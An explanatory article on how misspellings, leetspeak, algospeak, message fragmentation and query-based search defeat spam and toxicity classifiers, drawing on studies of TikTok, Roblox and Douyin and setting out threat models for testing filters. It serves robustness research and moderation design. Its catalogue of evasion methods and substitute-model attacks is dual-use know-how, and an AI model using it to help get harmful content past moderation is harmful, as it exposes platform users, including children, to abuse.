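# Misspellings, character changes and deliberate obfuscation against text classifiers

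## How a classifier reads letters and why spelling matters

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label or score to a piece of text. Email services use classifiers to divert spam, and discussion sites use them to find abusive comments. Changing a few letters can alter a classifier's output even when people can still read the message easily. Typing "prixe" for "prize" is probably a slip, while typing "pr1ze" is probably deliberate and may be an attempt to get past a filter. Researchers call either change a perturbation, as long as the meaning stays the same for human readers.

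### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers compute a score and then use it to choose a label. Google's machine learning lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes a spam filter built with logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted evidence and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0.75 means a 75% likelihood that the email is spam. The developers choose a threshold, and every email that scores above it goes to the spam folder. With a threshold of 0.5, emails scoring 0.51 and 0.99 both go there, but with a threshold of 0.95, only the email scoring 0.99 does.

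A classifier makes some mistakes at any threshold. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a spam email that reaches the inbox. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more spam through. Google warns against defaulting to 0.5 when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, or when spam is rare. For example, if only 0.01% of emails are spam, a million emails contain 100 spam messages. A filter that wrongly flags one in a hundred legitimate emails would flag roughly 10,000 of them, about 100 times the number of spam messages.

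Toxicity classifiers work the same way, though their score is harder to interpret. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a Google service that scores a comment by its perceived effect on a conversation. It defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive somebody out of the discussion. Publishers can use the score to warn a commenter before posting, to help moderators review comments, or to let readers hide comments they don't want to see. Researchers who use Perspective to find hateful posts generally set the threshold between 0.5 and 0.7.

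A misspelling that lowers a comment's score changes the label only if the score falls below the site's threshold. If the score drops from 0.84 to 0.70, a site with a threshold of 0.6 still flags the comment, but a site with a threshold of 0.8 does not. The same classifier looks robust on one site and fragile on the other, so anyone testing misspellings needs the scores as well as the labels.

### One word in four forms

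Before a model can score text, a tokeniser cuts it into the units the model reads, which may be words, pieces of words, characters or bytes. The choice of unit decides how much of a word survives a typing error. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) studies how large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) process typos internally. The tokeniser in that study keeps "young" as one unit but cuts "youneg", which has one extra letter, into "you" and "neg". The table shows how four kinds of tokeniser cut both spellings, with a raised dot marking the edge of a word. Only the word-piece row comes from the study; the other rows come from simple counting.

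| Unit | "young" | "youneg" | What survives of "young" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | young | the unknown-word token | nothing |
| Word pieces | young | you / neg | nothing |
| Runs of three characters | ·yo, you, oun, ung, ng· | ·yo, you, oun, une, neg, eg· | three runs of five |
| Bytes | 79 6F 75 6E 67 | 79 6F 75 6E 65 67 | all five bytes, in order |

A whole-word model has a fixed list of words. The course slides *Subword tokenization* give the example of a model that covers 50,000 words and replaces anything else with one placeholder, the unknown-word token. "Youneg" becomes that token, as would a rare surname or a string of random letters, so the model can't tell them apart.

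Making the word list longer has limited benefit, because the number of distinct words keeps growing as the text does. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the approximate relation $|V| = kN^{\beta}$, where $|V|$ is the number of distinct words, $N$ is the length of the text in words, $k$ is a constant and $\beta$ often falls between 0.44 and 0.56. Vocabulary grows a little faster than the square root of length.

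Models usually handle unfamiliar words by splitting them into word pieces. A model trained on text containing "low" and "newer" but not "lower" can still build "lower" from "low" and "er". The most common way to find the pieces is byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters, joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a training text into a new unit, and repeats. Jurafsky and Martin run it on the tiny text "set new new renew reset renew". The first merge joins "n" and "e", the second adds "w" to make "new", and by the eighth the vocabulary contains "renew" as a single unit.

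The tokeniser splits new text by replaying the same merges in the same order, so a typo that blocks one merge also blocks the later merges that depend on it. For example, "renew" becomes "renrw" if the second "e" is mistyped as "r", its keyboard neighbour. When the tokeniser applies those eight merges, it can no longer join "n" and "e", so the later merges that needed "new" fail as well, and the word comes out as the four units "re", "n", "r" and "w".

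Commercial tokenisers have vocabularies of 50,000 to 200,000 units, large enough that most English words are single units. In *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, those that kept whole words together tended to be more vulnerable to noise, because changing a single character broke a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments. Tokenisers that used smaller pieces split the clean and noisy versions more consistently. *TokSuite* measured vulnerability as the relative drop in accuracy, $(Acc_{clean} - Acc_{noisy})/Acc_{clean}$, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.25. These results are for language models in general rather than for toxicity or spam filters, though the tokenising step is the same.

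Character n-grams are short overlapping runs of letters, and the table uses runs of three. An altered letter changes only the runs that contain it. The loss is even smaller with bytes. UTF-8, the encoding that almost the entire web uses, stores each plain English letter as one byte, and a byte can take only 256 values, so there are no unknown units. Letters outside the basic English set take two or more bytes. A person sees one changed letter in "Youñg", but in UTF-8 two bytes, C3 and B1, replace the single byte 6E.

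Even when some units survive a spelling change, a model still has to learn that three familiar character sequences out of five, or a byte sequence with one unexpected byte, probably mean "young". Models built on characters or bytes have to learn more of this for themselves.

### How a misspelling removes the evidence

A toy version of the spam filter with invented weights illustrates the mechanism. The filter starts from −2.0, adds 0.8 for "claim" and 2.9 for "prize", and adds nothing for "your" or the unknown-word token. It turns the total $z$ into a score with the logistic formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

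"Claim your prize" totals 1.7 and scores 0.85. "Claim your prixe" loses the 2.9 that "prize" contributed, so its total falls to −1.2 and its score to 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags the correct spelling and passes the typo.

Now suppose the filter used runs of three characters and spread the 2.9 evenly over the five runs in "prize". Two of them, "·pr" and "pri", also occur in "prixe", so 1.16 of the evidence remains and the message scores 0.49. That is just below a threshold of 0.5, so the filter would miss the message, though a threshold of 0.4 would catch it. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which do not simply add up word weights, but they also have to work out a word's meaning from the units they receive.

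Splitting a misspelt word into pieces can do something worse than drop evidence, because the pieces have meanings of their own. If a misspelling of "young" leaves the piece "you", the classifier gets a pronoun that has nothing to do with age. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Sperduti and Moreo (2025), reports that Benamar and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in two French language models. They took 100 misspelt words from each of three collections of text and compared the models' internal representations of each word and its correct form by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity was low, at 0.19 for legal text, 0.27 for emails and 0.39 for medical text.

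Some of the harm may come from splitting a word into fragments, even when the word is spelled correctly. In one example from *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), a language model corrected its prediction after the researchers replaced "bury" with "hide", a synonym that avoided an awkward split. This single example is only suggestive, because a synonym changes more than the split.

People cope with misspellings far better than classifiers do. Sperduti and Moreo cite psycholinguistic work in which readers understood words with scrambled inner letters, as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. People also read "cl0sed" as "closed", and sometimes do not notice an error.

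A classifier can still label a text correctly when some of its words are misspelled. Agarwal and colleagues (2007) corrupted up to 40% of the words in two standard collections of texts sorted by topic, one of news stories and one of newsgroup posts, and their classifiers lost less accuracy than they expected. They explained that many of the damaged words carried little information and that plenty of other clues to the topic remained. An article about shipping can still be recognized by "ports" and "cargo" if "ships" is misspelled, but a short insult may depend on a single word. Newer models are vulnerable too. Moradi and Samwald (2021) found that RoBERTa, a widely used neural language model, lost 33% of its accuracy in text classification under artificial misspellings.

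### Counting the changes

Four small operations account for most of the misspellings that researchers test:

- Insertion adds a character: "misspell" becomes "missprell".
- Deletion removes one: "misspell" becomes "mispell".
- Substitution replaces one character with another: "nice" becomes "nite".
- An adjacent swap exchanges two neighbours: "nice" becomes "ncie".

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. This version is also called Levenshtein distance. The strings "young" and "youneg" are one edit apart, while "intention" and "execution", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, are five apart.

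A computer finds the minimum by filling in a grid. Let $D[i,j]$ be the distance between the first $i$ letters of one word and the first $j$ letters of the other. Each cell takes the cheapest of three routes:

$$D[i,j] = \min\big(D[i-1,j]+1,\;\; D[i,j-1]+1,\;\; D[i-1,j-1]+c\big)$$

The routes are deletion, insertion, and match or substitution, where $c$ is 0 if the two letters are the same and 1 if they differ. The grid below compares "nice" (down the side) with "ncie" (across the top).

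| | start | n | c | i | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| n | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| i | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| e | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A person would see one mistake in "ncie", but its Levenshtein distance from "nice" is 2, because the measure has no swap operation and counts the swapped letters as two substitutions. Damerau–Levenshtein distance adds the swap of adjacent letters as a fourth operation, so the distance becomes 1. Levenshtein also proposed a version that counts each substitution as 2, which raises the distance from "intention" to "execution" from 5 to 8. A claim that a filter withstands "one edit" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester names the variant, since a limit of one edit under plain Levenshtein distance excludes every swap.

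A single edit can turn a word into many different strings. With the 26 lower-case letters, "young" has 5 single deletions, 125 substitutions, 151 distinct insertions and 4 adjacent swaps, for a total of 285 altered forms. No list of known misspellings will contain all such forms for every word that matters to a filter.

Edit distance is a poor guide to readability. Deleting one letter from "friend" gives "fiend", which means nearly the opposite. Readers easily understand "woooooooooooo", even though it is many insertions away from any dictionary word.

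### Accidents, disguises and test data

Sperduti and Moreo found no agreed definition of a misspelling in linguistics or natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language). Several researchers sort misspellings by the writer's intent. An unintentional misspelling is a slip or a gap in knowledge. An intentional one may have an innocent purpose, such as stretching a word for emphasis, showing membership of a group or representing a dialect. Deliberate obfuscation is the narrower case in which the writer wants people to understand a message and a program to miss it. It includes leetspeak (digits or symbols in place of similar letters) and much of algospeak (wording chosen to get around automated moderation).

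Typing slips fall more or less anywhere, often on words that matter little to the classification, but somebody evading a filter alters the words that would trigger it. Two messages with the same number of edits can therefore pose different problems, and a filter that copes with typos may still fail against deliberate disguise. Stretching a word for emphasis appears to be the easy case. Nguyen and Grieve (2020) suggested that models can partly make sense of forms like "goooood" because people use them consistently to mark feeling, whereas accidental errors are haphazard.

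A separate question is where the misspellings in a test came from. Belinkov and Bisk (2018), who studied machine translation, divided them into natural and synthetic, and Sperduti and Moreo add a third class:

- Natural misspellings are real ones, found in the texts where people wrote them.
- Synthetic misspellings come from a program that applies rules, such as swapping random neighbours or hitting an adjacent key.
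- Hybrid misspellings are real errors, taken for instance from the correction history of Wikipedia, that researchers insert into clean text.

The data that Belinkov and Bisk called natural was hybrid by this definition. The classes describe how the data was made, and strings in different classes may be identical, since a program can easily produce an error that people also make. The classes also do not depend on intention, so a disguised insult copied from a real forum is a natural misspelling even if it was deliberate.

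### Why research grew after 2010

Before about 2010, most text on the web had been edited in some way. Researchers interested in misspellings mainly built tools to correct them, or worked on the errors that scanners make when they convert printed pages into text. Social networks then produced enormous amounts of unedited writing. Neural networks arrived at about the same time and seemed able to learn directly from raw text, so it was unclear whether spelling still needed to be corrected first. Belinkov and Bisk, along with other groups, showed that the new translation systems performed noticeably worse on misspelt text, and interest in the problem spread from there. Machine translation was the most studied task between 2017 and 2022, followed closely by sentiment analysis.

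According to Sperduti and Moreo, the number of papers then fell noticeably as large language models became dominant. New methods for resisting misspellings became especially scarce, which they attribute to the cost of experimenting on such large models. Researchers instead built benchmarks and diagnosed existing models. The few studies of large language models in the survey agree that misspellings still lower performance, though GPT-4 held up much better than the others when the errors were in the instructions. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the drops are probably a different size in current models.

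## How people alter words to avoid filters

People altered spellings online long before they had classifiers to evade. Text-message writers dropped vowels because messages had a length limit and typing one letter could take several key presses. Leetspeak, which turns "leet" into "l337", began on bulletin boards and in online games, partly as a joke on newcomers, and later spread across the internet. These habits saved effort or showed that the writer belonged to a group.

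Algospeak uses many of the same spellings to get past automated moderation. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) point out in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* that hiding a message from machines reverses the usual aim of secret writing, which is to hide the message from other people, even if a machine could decode it.

Chinese writers used similar methods against lists of banned keywords. Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so a writer can replace a blocked word with one that sounds the same or nearly the same. The replacement can use entirely different characters, so a filter that compares characters finds no match. A well-known example is "river crab", which sounds almost like the word for "harmony", an ironic slang term for censorship. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, cite a 2014 analysis by Zhang and colleagues of disguised Chinese names.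 Its categories include sound-alikes, characters split into their parts, translations and references to history.

### Eight kinds of alteration

The table gives a harmless example of each kind of alteration. The examples based on "prize" are invented, and the others come from research on algospeak. The last column shows the number of edits, measured by plain Levenshtein distance and ignoring capitals.

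| Kind | Example | Meaning | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | prizze | prize | 1 |
| Leetspeak | auti$m | autism | 1 |
| Spacing and punctuation | p.r.i.z.e | prize | 4 |
| Phonetic respelling | awetistic | autistic | 2 |
| Abbreviation | blk | Black | 2 |
| Emoji | the brain emoji | brain | 5 |
| Code word | clock app | TikTok | 8 |
| Splitting over messages | "pri", then "ze" | prize | neither message contains the word |

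A test that allows two edits per word would cover only four of these eight examples. The full stops in "p.r.i.z.e" add four edits, although a program can undo them by deleting punctuation inside words. "Clock app" is eight edits away from "TikTok", which has only six letters, so the two look unrelated by edit distance, but readers connect them through the sound of a clock.

One kind of alteration can also lead to another. TikTok users have written "lesbian" as "le$bian", then as "le$bean", and also as "le dollar bean", which spells out the name of the symbol. A program that changes "$" back to "s" turns "le$bian" into "lesbian" and "le$bean" into "lesbean", but it leaves "le dollar bean" unchanged because that spelling has no "$".

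### What TikTok creators do and what they believe

In June 2022, researchers compiled a list of 70 algospeak terms from news articles and from posts on Twitter, Reddit and TikTok. Twenty-one use an emoji, and 12 use leetspeak, a form of character substitution. Most of the other 37 are abbreviations, sound-alikes and ordinary words with a second meaning. The list is a better guide to the range of methods than to how often people use each one, because every term counts once and journalists tend to pick striking examples.

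The researchers then searched TikTok for each term and looked at up to ten videos that used it in its coded sense. They contacted 198 of the creators and interviewed 19, of whom 15 lived in the United States, two in the United Kingdom and two in Canada. The interviewees were 19 to 32 years old and had 14,000 to 554,100 followers. The researchers compiled the list of 70 examples before the interviews and used it to find people to interview, although Fillies and colleagues describe the examples as a product of the interviews.

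Most of these creators made videos that, as far as they could tell, broke no rule. Their subjects included sex education, gay and lesbian life, racism, books, comedy and pole dancing. Some used algospeak for purely commercial reasons. The researchers found three of the 19 through "blink in lio", an altered form of "link in bio", which directs viewers to the links on a creator's profile page. Creators who discussed abortion after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 also altered the word "abortion".

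The researchers left out videos that showed graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism, to protect themselves and their participants. The interviews therefore show that harmless users disguise words, but not how their numbers compare with those of harmful users. Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist who studies the same behaviour, told Diana Yates of the University of Illinois news bureau that TikTok's moderation falls disproportionately on users who are already marginalised. Several of the 19 creators thought so too, and said TikTok had restricted videos merely for containing words such as "lesbian" or "gay".

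The creators had little direct knowledge of what TikTok filtered, so they inferred it from trial and error, the platform's rules and what other creators avoided. Sixteen of the 19 concluded that TikTok scanned captions, hashtags and on-screen text for keywords, and one believed in a secret list of banned words. Several suspected that TikTok also scanned speech, so some whispered sensitive words or replaced them with coded ones. Others added the caption "fake body" to videos of people in light clothing, expecting it to stop the system from classifying the videos as nudity. But one creator who spoke openly about abortion rights was surprised that others thought they needed to disguise the topic.

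These beliefs may be wrong even when they come from experience. TikTok's automated system passes possible violations to human moderators, and users can also report videos, so a removal that follows a particular word may have another cause. One creator said that a video about gay and transgender issues reached other users only on the eleventh attempt, with a lot of algospeak in it. The new wording may have helped, or the earlier attempts may have failed for unrelated reasons. The researchers found firmer evidence when they searched TikTok for the 70 terms. Three returned a helpline number or a reminder of TikTok's rules instead of videos, so the search function evidently recognised those three.

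All 19 creators reported fewer problems after they switched to algospeak, and one put its success rate at 90%. They could not check how the same videos would have fared without it. Many thought that a disguised word stopped working once it became popular. Creators of sex-education videos said that TikTok easily recognised leetspeak, so people moved on to respellings based on sound and then to new words, emoji and gestures. If they are right, the forms easiest to generate with a program are also among the first to stop working.

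### Sorting the methods

Fillies and Paschke (2024), in *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, sorted just under 70 terms from the research literature into seven strategies, and Fillies and colleagues later traced those terms to the TikTok list. One term can belong to more than one strategy:

- altering the spelling so that the result is not a word
- altering the spelling so that the result is a different, existing word
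- abbreviating
- replacing a word with an emoji or another picture
- paraphrasing
- giving an ordinary word a new meaning
- respelling by sound

A dictionary check can detect only one of the two spelling strategies, because it flags strings that are not words but misses real words in the wrong place. Context can help with both. Fillies and Paschke asked GPT-4 to recover the intended word or concept, and it succeeded for 79.4% of the terms alone and 98.5% with an example sentence. The terms had already appeared in published research, so GPT-4 may have met many of them in training, and the result is weaker evidence of how well it handles new disguises. Fillies and colleagues later used the same seven strategies to test how far a writer can disguise a sentence before its meaning is lost.

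Firoozfar and colleagues designed a scheme to cover more than one platform or language. They defined its 11 classes by how a writer hides a meaning and how a reader recovers it, and deliberately ignored the writer's motive and the topic. The scheme includes changed spellings, sound-alikes, shortened forms, and systematic codes such as ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet. It also has classes for nicknames of particular people or companies, hints, metaphors, and switches to another language or script. Many of these leave no trace of the original spelling, so a test built only from character edits cannot represent them.

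Firoozfar and colleagues also measured how hard such language is to detect. Two annotators read 1,400 TikTok captions from March to May 2026 and 600 Bluesky posts from October 2025 to January 2026, and marked every expression that carried a hidden meaning. They found at least one in 44.8% of the 2,000 posts, so a program that always answered "nothing hidden" would be right 55.2% of the time.

A conventional classifier that read character sequences reached 68.4% accuracy. The researchers never put posts with the same source keyword in both the training and test sets, so this classifier had to handle unfamiliar terms. GPT-5.4, a large language model, reached 78.5% without a list of mechanisms in its instructions and 84.3% with the 11-class scheme. Finding the exact expression was harder, and the best model at this, Sonnet 4.6, located 66% of the marked expressions.

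### How Roblox players respond to a filter

The TikTok creators described their behaviour from memory, and TikTok did not tell them exactly what had triggered a restriction. On Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, the chat filter replaces suspect words with hash marks, so players can immediately see what it caught and try again.

Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, observed players altering words to avoid filters. Roblox offers no way to download chat, so the researchers recorded the screen on public servers of four popular games (Brookhaven RP, Adopt Me!, Royal High and Berry Avenue RP). Each game had one setting for ages 9 and over and another for ages 13 and over. Software then converted the images of the chat window into text. In a two-hour sample that the researchers also transcribed by hand, the software recovered 91.76%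 of the messages, and its text closely matched the manual transcript.

The final collection contains 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. The filter had masked something in 88,273 of those messages, or about 4.3%.

To study evasion, Kaushik and Hasan looked only at users whose messages the filter had already masked, on the assumption that these people were the most likely to try to get around it. They set a minimum of seven masked messages per user. They then divided the candidates by game and by the share of their messages that the filter had masked, so that a few very active people or a single game would not dominate. They read 12,612 messages from 94 users and stopped when further users revealed no new technique. They described six techniques:

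- Multi-line fragmentation: a player spreads a word or sentence over several messages, or sends the missing part separately after the filter masks it.
- Lexical retry: a player gives the same information in another form, for example by writing digits as words or changing the order of a sentence.
- Altered spelling: a player adds, drops or replaces letters, respells a word by its sound, or inserts spaces and punctuation.
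- Code words: a player uses a short substitute that the surrounding messages make clear.
- Leetspeak: a player picks digits or symbols for their sound as well as their shape.
- Probing: a player tries several versions of a blocked term to learn which ones the filter lets through.

Fragmentation was the most frequent technique in the messages Kaushik and Hasan read. It works when a filter checks each message separately, because no single message contains enough to trigger it, so they recommend that Roblox check whole conversations. The "code words" they found were all insults or swear words, mostly abbreviated. These resemble the abbreviations on the TikTok list more than a term like "clock app", which depends on a shared convention.

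The six techniques overlap. Probing and lexical retry describe how a player reacts to the filter, while leetspeak and altered spelling describe what the text looks like, so one message can fall into both groups. Kaushik and Hasan use one exchange to illustrate both fragmentation and code words. They give no count for each technique, and counting them would require clearer boundaries between the categories.

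A test set of isolated altered messages leaves out much of how people adapt to a filter. A Roblox player who changes a word after seeing the hash marks knows that the last version was blocked. One player in the study complained in the chat that the filter was masking a name, then described the name piece by piece until it was clear. To reproduce this, a tester has to base each attempt on the filter's response to the previous one.

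The sample excludes players who disguise their words so well that the filter never masks them. It also can't be used to estimate what proportion of players try to evade the filter, because its 94 users are fewer than one in a thousand of those recorded. Kaushik and Hasan covered four games, left out private servers, and acknowledge that they may have missed some slang. Many players are children who misspell words by accident, so an odd spelling isn't always a disguise.

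The collection method adds its own errors. Kaushik and Hasan say that some noise remained after transcription, and a misread letter can look exactly like a deliberately altered one. They also removed near-duplicates, defined as strings more than 85% similar, which could have deleted the smallest respellings. If a player resent "the prize is mine" with one letter changed, the two strings would be about 94% similar. The amount of footage is also unclear, because the researchers say they recorded each combination of game and age setting continuously for seven days, which would come to 1,344 hours, but they give a total of 336.

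### Coded terms on Douyin and Kwai

Code words are also common in Chinese short videos. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and its competitor Kwai. They set up accounts that behaved like teenagers' accounts and collected the videos the platforms recommended. They then looked for disguises in the titles, captions, on-screen text and speech of 1,755 videos that human annotators had judged potentially harmful to teenagers.

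Zhou and colleagues found 13 kinds of coded term, mostly everyday phrases or positive idioms with a second meaning that regular viewers know. At least 11.05% of the 1,755 videos, or about 194, contained at least one of them. Another 23.36% or more used what they call noise injection, in which creators surrounded the harmful material with irrelevant slogans or many emoji, or hid part of the picture behind a visual effect. A spelling corrector would not help with any of this, because the words in the slogans and idioms are spelled correctly.

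Zhou and colleagues call 11.05% a conservative lower bound, which is reasonable insofar as they counted only terms they recognised. But other features of the study push the figure up. They found their first harmful videos by browsing, then used keywords that recurred in them to steer the simulated accounts towards more. Videos with recognisable terms were therefore more likely to enter the sample. The list of 13 terms also includes cigarette brands and "betel nut", the ordinary name of an addictive substance, so some of the videos in the 11.05% may contain no disguised terms.

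Videos that used coded terms or noise were significantly more likely to stay online through their first month than undisguised ones. That fits the idea that disguise works, but the comparison was not controlled. The undisguised videos that the platforms removed often combined explicit footage with blunt captions, and the footage alone may have led to their removal.

### How common evasion is

The available percentages measure different things, and none of them gives the share of all online posts that contain a disguised word.

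| Figure | What it counts | Why it is not a general rate |
|---|---|---|
| 44.8% | posts with a hidden meaning, in Firoozfar and colleagues' set of 2,000 | the researchers deliberately added posts containing likely coded terms |
| At least 11.05% | videos with a known coded term, in Zhou and colleagues' set of 1,755 | annotators had already judged every video harmful |
| 4.3% | Roblox messages that the filter partly or wholly masked | it counts what the filter caught, including words with no disguise |

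The 44.8% figure combines posts that Firoozfar and colleagues selected at random with posts selected for their vocabulary. Only the posts chosen at random could support an estimate for the two platforms.

In a larger collection of 168,165 recommended videos, Zhou and colleagues' classifier identified 10,268 (6.11%) as potentially harmful. If 11.05% of those also used a coded term, harmful videos with coded terms would make up about 0.7% of everything the simulated accounts received. This estimate is rough because the 11.05% rate comes from a sample gathered in a different way. It also leaves out harmless videos that used coded terms, and the TikTok interviews suggest there could be many of them.

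Surveys can reach those users, but the only available figure is weak. A student column in the Archer Oracle quotes an unnamed survey in which almost a third of Americans on social media and gaming sites said they had used emoji or alternative phrases to get around banned terms. The answers depend on people's memory and on what they believed the platforms had banned. The figure also doesn't measure frequency, so someone who did it once counts the same as someone who does it daily.

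None of these studies measured how often disguised messages get past a live filter compared with the same messages in plain words. There is also no reliable estimate of how common altered spellings, emoji and code words are relative to each other, which a tester needs to decide how much of a test set each should fill. A breakdown of the posts Firoozfar and colleagues collected would partly reflect their search terms, and the 70 TikTok terms have no usage counts. Collections of misspellings that people wrote can supply authentic examples, but most of these were accidental rather than attempts to hide something.

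## Deciding which writers to test against

Nobody has measured how often people use each kind of alteration, but a tester can still state which kind of writer a test imitates. This description, called a threat model, covers who alters the text, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Without one, a result such as "the filter caught 80% of misspelled insults" means little, because the misspellings may have been accidental, or they may have come from a person who made five attempts or a program that made five hundred.

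### The parts of a threat model

*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes one such writer on social media, who has an ordinary account and knows nothing about the moderation system's design or training data. After each post, the writer sees whether the system judged it safe or unsafe, and sometimes a confidence score. The writer can change only the message, and wants the system to let it through while people still recognise its harmful meaning.

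*The Attack Generator* (2019), on attacks against image classifiers, groups details about an attacker into goals, knowledge and capabilities. It also assumes that people should not notice the change, which suits photographs better than text. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, observe that readers can see any change to text. A spammer doesn't mind if a customer notices the odd spelling, as long as the customer understands the offer. Changes to text can therefore be visible, but the message must stay readable.

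The writer's aim determines which texts belong in the test. Somebody evading a filter wants a harmful message labeled harmless and gains nothing from the opposite mistake. Researchers call this a targeted attack. In a non-targeted attack, any wrong label counts as a success. Eger and Benz (2020) used non-targeted attacks in *From Hero to Zéroe*, a benchmark of character-level changes, although they note that a spammer would care about only one direction. The choice affects the measured success rate. Suppose a filter correctly labels 500 toxic and 500 harmless comments, and altered spellings flip 100 of the toxic labels and 20 of the harmless ones. The attack success rate is 12% over all the comments but 20% over the toxic ones, and only the 20% matters to an evader.

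A writer may know anything from nothing about the model to all of its internal parameters. With the parameters, a program can calculate which character to change. Without them, the writer has only black-box access and learns from the model's outputs. Such a writer can still train a similar classifier, search for spellings that fool it, and send only the best ones to the real filter. According to *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous* (2025), this works because the two models separate the labels in similar places. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues successfully attacked Perspective this way, using BERT (an earlier relative of RoBERTa) as the substitute. A threat model should therefore count queries to a substitute as well as queries to the filter.

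Real services also limit queries. *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous* cites an OpenAI chatbot model that accepted 50 messages a day.

How much a writer learns from a query depends on the feedback. Suppose a misspelling lowers a comment's score but leaves it above the site's threshold. A writer who sees the score learns that the change helped and can add another, while one who sees only "blocked" learns that this version failed. Roblox's hash marks fall between the two because they show which part of the message the filter caught.

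A test needs exact rules for the changes a writer can make. Pruthi and colleagues allow a letter to be inserted, deleted, swapped with the one next to it, or replaced by a neighbouring letter on the keyboard. They don't allow changes to a word's first or last letter, to words shorter than four letters, or to very common words. These rules reduce the number of one-edit forms of "young" from 285 to about 120.

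A test that requires altered messages to stay readable should specify who must be able to read them. Spam has to make sense to strangers, while a message to followers can rely on a shared convention. Le and colleagues also consider human moderators, and call an alteration stealthy if a moderator does not take it for the work of a machine. Stealth matters much more to someone who sends thousands of messages than to a child who sends one.

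### Three writers

The table describes three writers that cover most of what a tester needs. The limits of five queries, 500 queries and two edits are examples, and a tester should replace them with figures from the service's own logs and rate limits.

| Part | Careless typist | Persistent user | Search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | none | get one message past the filter | find any permitted change that gets a message past the filter |
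| Knowledge | none | spellings seen elsewhere, guesses about the filter | none of the model's internals |
| Queries | none | up to 5 per message | up to 500 per message |
| Feedback | ignored | blocked or not blocked | a score every time |
| Permitted changes | accidental slips in any word | any respelling a person would type, including symbols and spaces | up to two single-character edits, inside words of four letters or more |
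| Readers | anyone | the intended recipients | people who see only the altered version |

A tester imitates a careless typist by corrupting words without looking at the classifier's output. The test needs harmless texts as well as harmful ones, because a slip can turn an innocent word into a rude one and cause a false positive. The tester makes several random versions of each text and compares the average accuracy and false positive rate with those on the clean text.

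Eger and Benz's procedure comes close to imitating a careless writer, since their program picks words at random until it has altered about 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in a text. Few careless people misspell eight words in ten, so only the 20% level suits this writer.

To test against a persistent user, the tester starts with harmful messages that the filter blocks when spelled normally. The tester then submits up to five altered versions of each message, one at a time, choosing each based on the last result, and records the cumulative share of messages that have got through after each attempt. The altered versions should use spellings that people have written and change the words likely to trigger the filter.

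A test that allows only one attempt can badly understate how often a user who can try several times gets past the filter. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeded would be $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches "pr1ze" may well catch "priz3" too. The true figure could be much lower, so the tester should replay whole sequences of attempts rather than estimate their success rate from single attempts.

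The number of attempts also depends on the platform. Kaushik and Hasan found that a small number of Roblox users accounted for most of the masked messages and kept trying after the filter caught them. They recommend stricter moderation for users once the filter has masked their messages more than a set number of times. If a platform adopts such a rule, the test should stop the persistent user at the same point.

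The search program starts from the same blocked messages, but it receives a score after every query and keeps the changes that lower it. A tester should report the share of messages that get through after 10, 50, 100 and 500 queries, because a single figure doesn't show how quickly the filter failed. People must also read the versions that get through, or gibberish will be counted as a success.

A message of ten words like "young" has about 2,850 one-edit versions if every letter is open to change, so even 500 queries reach fewer than a fifth of them. With one edit in each of two words, there are about 3.7 million versions. The program therefore has to choose which versions to try first, and the same filter will look weaker against a program that chooses better.

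Few people who post insults run search programs like this, though a spam business or a researcher might. For most sites, the program is a stress test, and people disagree about whether its results apply to ordinary users.

### The case that spelling changes are realistic

The argument for testing with small character changes has three premises:

1. People who evade a filter still need other people to read the message.
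2. Small spelling changes usually leave a message readable.
3. Filters often fail on such changes.

If all three hold, evaders have a reason and the means to misspell words, so a test made of misspellings is realistic.

No one in the dispute denies that evaders need readers, but they may not need every reader. "Le dollar bean" works because regular TikTok viewers know it, and it doesn't hurt the writer if strangers are confused.

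The evidence that altered text stays readable is good but not uniform. Pruthi and colleagues leave the first and last letters unchanged because of psycholinguistic work on scrambled words, but Le and colleagues point out that an edit can turn "dumb" into "dub", a different word. Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, tested a more favourable case, spellings that people had really used online. They put these into comments from a standard toxicity collection and asked crowd workers to judge each altered sentence. The workers approved 78.4% of the 1,707 sentences that remained after the researchers dropped tasks in which workers could not point out the altered word, but rejected more than 30% of those in which a word had lost letters or gained special characters. The workers saw the clean sentence alongside the altered one, so the result is weak evidence of how well a reader would understand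 the altered sentence alone.

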